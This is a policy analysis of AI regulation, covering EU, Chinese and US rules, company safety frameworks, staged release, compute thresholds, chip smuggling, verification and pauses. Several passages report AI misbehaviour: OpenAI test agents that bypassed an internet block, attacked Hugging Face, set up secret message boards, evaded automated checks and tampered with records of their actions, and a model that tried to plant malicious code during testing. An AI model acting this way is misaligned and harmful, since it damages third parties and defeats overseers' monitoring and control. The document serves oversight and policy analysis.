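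The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's September 2026 revenue rate of about $65 billion a year, 3% would be nearly $2 billion. California's $1 million fine would be about eight minutes of revenue.

A code of practice from July 2025 details the Act's requirements, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Before releasing a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, and they usually have independent experts evaluate the model. They can then release it without waiting for the office's approval. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most leading American developers signed the code, but xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

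The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, mainly postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The postponement does not cover general-purpose models. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, effective 2 December. Lawmakers didn't need a forecast for that ban, because the apps were already doing harm.

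A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers damage will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Companies can't claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

### China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where many developers need the government's agreement before they offer a model to the public. Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 9 gives a provider the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content (Chen, 2025, *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development*). Some critics of the draft thought this burden was too heavy and likely to hold back the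 technology.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this requirement applies even to ordinary chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

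Under a technical document that regulators published in February 2024, the provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. When people check the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

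If a service in China produces illegal content, the provider must stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order changes and suspend the service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity carry their own fines. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

Other governments could copy the procedure, but the test is designed mainly to control a chatbot's answers. A model could pass it and still attack strangers' computers during a long task. The measures also require providers to obtain training data from lawful sources, but they don't cover models that a company uses only internally, although companies use the most capable models internally first.

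### Developers' own safety frameworks

Companies had already adopted safety frameworks before the American laws made them public and partly enforceable. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that frontier developers should have such frameworks and publish them. This is less strict than what was debated in 2023, when OpenAI advocated government licences for powerful models.

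In a framework of this kind, a company makes conditional promises. It names a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company must add specified safeguards before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further. The company doesn't have to predict when a model will cross a threshold, but it must know which abilities to look for and have tests that detect them.

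Companies have strengthened these frameworks in some ways and weakened them in others. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the third version, from February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful rivals carried on. It also committed to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for improving its safeguards, and to have outsiders review some of the reports. Those reviews have made its judgments easier to challenge. For instance, METR staff questioned whether Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

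OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Models with "critical" capability require safeguards during development. The revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

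Google DeepMind mostly tightened its conditions in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, addressed models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down, and extended some safety reviews to models it uses only internally.

The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI show the main weakness of voluntary conditions. A company can loosen them when they become expensive, which is when they are most needed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to follow its current plan but do not stop it from adopting a weaker one.

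### Staged release: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to the public later, or never. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The aim was to give defenders a head start on attackers, who would eventually get similar models.

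Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached that level around November. The practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear. Anthropic could act in April because it tested the finished model and had not yet released it.

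On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary customers could use most of its abilities but not the riskiest ones. If the safeguards had proved inadequate, Anthropic could have changed them or withdrawn the model. It later withdrew the model for several weeks to comply with export controls.

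The case also affected government policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the Mythos announcement among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. The review is voluntary, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by two members of Congress.

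Staged release limits misuse well because it controls who can use a model and for what, but it does much less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. For example, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project while a British government institute was testing it with permission, so choosing users carefully would not have prevented the attempt.

### The White House Accord

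The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
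2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer checks the one below it. The outside auditor makes the accord stricter on paper than the Californian law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

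Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories already followed several of the recommended practices, so some of their promises require little change. Deutscher also notes that such safeguards don't always work. OpenAI, for instance, already had a mechanism to keep its test agents off the internet, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face bypassed it.

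On 3 December, the companies and the government's task force agreed on deadlines for the accord. The signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have also not fully defined the "key areas" that their controls must monitor, as the Chinese technology site ITHome noted. Auditors hired in December might therefore start work before the scope of their audits is settled.

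The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims already rest entirely on tests by developers or by outside assessors the developers select.

### Three bills in Congress

Some American legislators wanted to require approval before release even before the incidents of 2026. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have barred anyone from putting an advanced AI system on the market until the system met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy.

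The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would combine federal duties for developers with limits on state regulation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

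*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
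| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Updated version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rule for release | Allowed unless the government intervenes | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards |
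| Limits on pace | None | None | Regulator may impose them |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which divides developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP into three tiers. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Those with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A third tier, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to let a licensed verification organisation assess its safeguards continuously.

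The verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the weak form of the precautionary principle, because a company could release a risky model if the benefits were large enough. The calculation is also very hard because experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of thousands.

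Under the July version, fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The July version would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Trahan has since dropped that clause. She released an updated summary on 19 November, ahead of the full text, according to Targeted News Service.

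The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced as part of an AI safety package, would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's existing approach official. The administration's 30-day review is legally voluntary, but OpenAI has already had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed the model.

These two bills differ mainly in who must prove what. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may sell a model unless the Secretary can justify an emergency order, and in the July version the Secretary bears the burden of proof if the company objects. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before putting a model on the market. If the evidence is too weak to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, the model would tend to reach the market under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act.

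Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, a rule that would probably have covered Hugging Face's losses. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow or what companies put into developing models, and could require meaningful human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, which is one of the aims of Amodei's proposed "speed limit".

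Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, argues that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about thirtyfold in that time, so the regulator would be writing standards for models very different from those its staff could study when the law passed.

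The bills also differ over whether the government or private organisations should do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours licensed private verifiers because many of the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and a paying market would attract the talent and investment to develop them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But it also warns that requiring models to pass government tests is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep up with every new model.

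### Which conditions work when prediction fails?

Approval depends most on accurate prediction. Although a regulator can test a finished model instead of predicting what training will produce, it must still judge how the model will behave over millions of tasks, with tools that nobody has built yet and users who are trying to misuse it. If that judgment is wrong, approval can do harm by making a dangerous model look safe. Safety plans have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because they protect only against dangers the company foresaw. Audits depend on prediction if the auditor has to decide whether a model is safe, but hardly at all if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its plan.

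Incident reporting works even if nobody foresaw the incident. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the incident had been reportable from that day, New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's 15-day rule by 4 August. Other developers could then have searched their own records for agents that built secret message boards, and governments would not have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

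However, the attack may not meet the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to evade automated checks and tamper with records of their actions, so a regulator could argue that the attack qualified, though a company's lawyers could dispute this.

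Lawmakers can fix this without predicting anything if they also require reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a critical incident without mentioning injury. The Great American AI Act doesn't require actual harm either, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the act leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer, which the state laws include. Combining the two would cover most of what happened in July.

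Liability doesn't require regulators to foresee a particular danger either. But like Gans's version of the idea, it works best when the harm is small enough that the company can afford to pay for it.

Being able to shut models down also helps against surprises. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). A developer could use the switch whatever the model was doing wrong, but only if someone noticed in time. OpenAI could already turn off its agents in July, but it traced the attack to them only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

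## Could limits on AI be enforced, and would they work?

A limit on AI works only if officials can tell when a developer has reached it and if it binds the developers who could cause serious harm. Critics doubt that either condition would be met. They also argue that limits on American companies would let China take the lead, that nobody could verify an international agreement, and that a pause would end in a dangerous leap in AI capabilities.

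### Why rules count computing power

California's law, the EU's AI Act and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all use training compute to pick out the most powerful models. A developer knows how much compute a model will need before training starts, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of text, but it can't measure the model's abilities until later.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10^26 operations (FLOP), California's threshold, would take 30,000 of these chips more than three months. It would draw about 40 megawatts, enough electricity for some 30,000 homes. Few companies can afford a run that large, so a high threshold does not affect small developers.

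But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 divided by 3 × 3). A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 will no longer cover it.

Threefold is close to an older estimate of 2.83 times a year, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the central estimate at about six times a year. Counting only the most efficient models of each period raises that estimate to about nine, with a range from three to 40.

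| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |

At the middle rate, a model that only just meets California's compute threshold today could be matched in 15 months by one that falls below the EU's, which is ten times lower. Individual companies also report efficiency gains. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its Kimi K3 model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

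Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this cuts the price of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6.6 million in two years.

A fixed compute threshold also fails by becoming too broad. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that once covered only a few of the largest developers will soon cover many ordinary ones. Legislators could raise it to keep pace, but they would then exempt models as capable as the ones that first worried them.

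For the same reason, a cap on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods would raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year on its scale if compute stayed fixed. Fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 units, so a cap that held compute constant would remove a little under half of the yearly gain.

That may understate the effect of a cap on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes: the switch to the transformer design and the better balance between model size and training text that Chinchilla introduced. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If new methods depend this much on scale, a cap would also slow progress from those methods, and small developers would gain less from them than the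 averages suggest.

The simplest remedy, lowering the threshold on a schedule, would eventually require regulators to watch a very large number of developers. At a sixfold yearly fall, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10^23 within three years, which is less than the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore advises that monitoring either expand over time or cover a lot of compute from the start.

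Another remedy is to measure what models can do. Lifland and colleagues suggest combining many tests into a single score and keeping some of them private so developers can't train for them. Regulators could then tighten or loosen their limits as the score changed. Some laws already combine compute with other criteria, such as a developer's revenue.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a rough measure is good enough for deciding which models to test. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. This argument works well for conditions on release, where the tests then give a better measurement. It is less convincing for a hard cap, where developers may not build a model above the threshold at all.

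### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, regulators can't supervise everyone who runs it, and users can strip out its safeguards. This matters because, by most measures, such models are only months behind the frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each major open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length and found a lag of about 4.4 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the historical lag of Chinese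 and open models at around eight months.

These figures differ partly because general indexes and task lengths measure different skills. The figures also cover only models sold to the public. AI companies often have stronger models in-house, so the gap to the most capable models is probably larger.

Given a lag of a few months, a government that keeps an American model off the market can only delay the spread of its abilities, unless it also restricts the developers of open models. In August, IFP predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It urged the US government to use the four months until then to repair vulnerable software.

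The forecast was about right. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in December the Chinese model became the first open model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights had been public for a month by then, so it came about five months after Anthropic's model.

Moonshot had tried to make its model less useful to attackers. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks before training the release version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) adds that the company also removed such material from the reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general coding skills. Moonshot also trained a version with this material left in and gave both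 versions its own test of exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This shows that a developer of open models can reduce a particular danger before release, while it still controls the model. Filtering should also last longer than a trained refusal, because removing a refusal only restores an ability the model already has. To add an ability the model never learned, someone must collect the data and train the model on it.

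But the effect was small compared with the progress between generations. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because attackers mostly need general programming skill. Even the filtered model matched Mythos 5. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus.

The earlier Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking, possibly by accident. In tests by the British institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which contain little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If so, Anthropic's safeguards weakened a competitor's model as well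 as its own. The protection was short-lived, since the next version of Kimi closed most of the gap.

Governments could ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Open models also help defenders, because hospitals or small software projects can check their own code without sending it to an outside company. The most practical course may be to treat the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. When a closed model shows a new dangerous ability, defenders have several months before anyone can download a model that matches it.

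### Smuggled chips

Even if nobody can recall a finished model, governments can try to control the chips that developers need to train the next one. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China for this purpose. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

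Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose acquisition of chips McGuire (2026) describes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In late 2023, three weeks after the United States had barred sales to any company with headquarters in China, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new entity in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres, yet it later raised billions of dollars in financing and spent it on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

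Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew, and McGuire points out that the most important number is still unknown, which is how many chips reached China.

The episode shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that depends on who owns a company. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. The government had already closed some gaps. McGuire reports that since November, exporters have needed a licence to ship AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Chinese companies may no longer rent large quantities of the chips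 they are forbidden to buy. But they could still buy chips through affiliates inside the United States.

Supporters of export controls reply that the controls can slow a rival even if some chips get through. Smugglers pay more, get fewer chips and can't easily obtain repairs or build one huge cluster. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that smuggling and theft might let China stay one to two years behind instead of four to five.

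Measured lags are now much shorter than even the smaller of those figures. Either Chinese developers are getting more chips than the essay assumed, or they need fewer. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which would support the first explanation, while the company's efficiency gains support the second. A limit on training that relied on chip controls alone would therefore be weak, and would get weaker as the compute needed for a given capability fell.

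### Would China take the lead?

President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. An essay in Lawfare documents how American politicians of both parties have cited the race with China for years, usually to argue against regulation in general. The essay disputes that the United States must win such a race at all costs.

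China's government also criticized the calls. *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (Collins, 2026) reports that its foreign ministry accused their supporters of "fearmongering" and that Beijing saw a "Cold War playbook" at work. But Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so China was responding to more than a proposal to slow down. Its reaction is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a proposal to bind both countries equally.

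Less than two weeks later, President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the Chinese statement light on details.

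If something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border, one government could use a hotline to tell the other that runaway agents were responsible and not its own army. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but the two countries seem to fear some of the same things. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, citing the danger to critical infrastructure.

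Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on American companies would also leave Chinese ones with less to copy or steal. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

How much this matters depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the claim that copying accounts for most of it. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. American companies also distil each other's models.

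A pause in the United States would also take time to slow Chinese developers who rely on copying American work. Suppose China is eight months behind and the United States pauses for a year. Chinese developers would still have eight months of American work to copy, so they might catch up at their usual speed. After that, they would have to rely on their own research. If they could advance at half their usual pace without copying, the United States would still lose its lead, but China would be two months ahead when the pause ended, rather than the four months expected if copying made no difference.

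Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow the United States by about two months, by Lifland's estimate. That is shorter than any of the estimates of China's lag above, so the United States could keep its lead even if China ignored the rule. But if the true lag is closer to Raschka's three months than to IFP's eight, a delay much longer than two months could end that lead. Anthropic wants to widen the lead by tightening chip controls and obstructing distillation. That might allow more time for safety work, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate.

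Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly for its practical uses and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, though both sides of this debate tend to assume that China is racing towards it. Such a government might have less reason to exploit an American pause. But its priorities could change if a pause gave China a chance to take the lead, and Chinese companies already compete at the frontier whatever their government prefers.

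### What inspectors could check

Any lasting limit on both countries would need a way to detect cheating. IFP thinks the United States could already enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, without new technology. An international agreement would be much harder to enforce, because with today's tools the parties would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for a pause, since inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre is shut down than that its chips are doing only permitted work.

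Chip tracking can show where a chip is, but not what it is computing, and it helps only with chips that still report to the system. Nvidia has developed a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to help detect smuggling.

Inspectors who visit a data centre can confirm that the chips exist and that nobody has moved them, but only if they can see everything. According to Mollman, Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors examine some of its boxes. This apparent unwillingness was enough to end sales, but it didn't show how many chips had gone missing or where they were.

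Other tools would check the computing work itself. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and serving customers. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If 1% of the computations broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to about a quarter. Random checks would miss forbidden work in a data centre that nobody has declared, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

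None of these tools is ready. IFP optimistically estimates that "barely 50 people" worldwide work on the technology. Progress is slow partly because the hardware researchers need to practise on is expensive. A single rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster would cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught.

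Embedded evaluators can learn things that meters cannot measure, because they can ask which models a company uses in its research, read its training plans and test unreleased models. But they can miss things. OpenAI's own staff did not realise for days that about 700 of their agents were attacking Hugging Face, so an outsider with the same access might not have noticed either. Evaluators also depend on what the company lets them publish, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. And the United States and China seem very unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their leading AI companies.

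Limits on AI are usually compared to nuclear arms control. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the location and movement of their weapons.

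Eighteen visits a year were enough because each side declared every missile and bomber, inspectors could choose which bases to check, and satellites could spot new missile silos. A small violation also mattered little, because an extra 1% would have been 15 or 16 warheads, too few to change the balance between the two countries.

AI leaves inspectors a much smaller margin for error. If a country had three million chips like the H100, 1% of them would be 30,000, enough for the training run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier. Unlike missiles, chips can also switch uses within hours, from answering customers' questions to training a model. And the number of chips inspectors must find keeps shrinking. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 830 in two years and draw little more than one megawatt, which a large office building could supply.

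Supporters of an agreement can answer that verification doesn't have to be perfect. American arms negotiators in the 1980s asked only that they could detect a significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a treaty signed soon would be easier to verify than one signed later, because frontier training still needs sites that are hard to conceal. However, inspections can stop even after countries have agreed to them. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

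### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Some critics think a pause would be harmful even if everyone obeyed it. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so when the pause ended, developers would use them all at once and models would improve in a single leap instead of in steps. Researchers would have no intermediate models to study, and society would have less time to adapt.

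If the growth rates given earlier continued through a one-year pause, the compute available for the largest training runs would grow fivefold and better methods would make training six times as efficient. The first model trained after the pause could then have the equivalent of 30 times the compute of the last one trained before it.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Effective compute of the first new model, compared with the last |
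|---|---|
| Chip supply and research | 30 times |
| Research only | 6 times |
| Chip supply only | 5 times |
| Neither | The same |

The top row depends on several assumptions. The pause must cover training but leave the chip industry and research untouched. Companies must keep buying chips at the old rate even though they are not allowed to use them to train larger models. Ideas must also accumulate without large experiments to test them, which is doubtful if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, much of the progress in methods depends on growing compute. Finally, the limit must end all at once.

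Even then, the leap would at worst bring developers to the level they would have reached without the pause, since effective compute would otherwise have grown 30-fold over the same year. The objection is therefore to the suddenness of the leap, and its strength depends on how much people learn from the models in between. Amodei thinks they learn a great deal. People who believe that researchers could spend years studying existing models will worry less about missing a few generations.

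Governments could make the leap more gradual by lifting the limit in stages. If they allowed effective compute to double every month, developers would need about five months to use up a 30-fold increase, and evaluators could examine each generation of models. The draft treaty goes further by restricting research and tracking chips, so that less effective compute can build up while the limit is in place.

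A partial pause has the opposite problem of gaining too little time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining gains only two or three days, because other research continues. A gain that small would not cause a leap, but it would not achieve much either. To gain much time, a pause has to stop most of what drives progress.

Measures that make a pause affordable could also make its end more abrupt. IFP and the AI Futures Project both propose that companies move chips from developing models to serving customers. Companies would keep earning money, so they would probably keep buying chips. If the agreement then collapsed, they could switch all of those chips back to training within days, too quickly for any government to lift the limit in stages.

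## What would limits cost, and who would pay?

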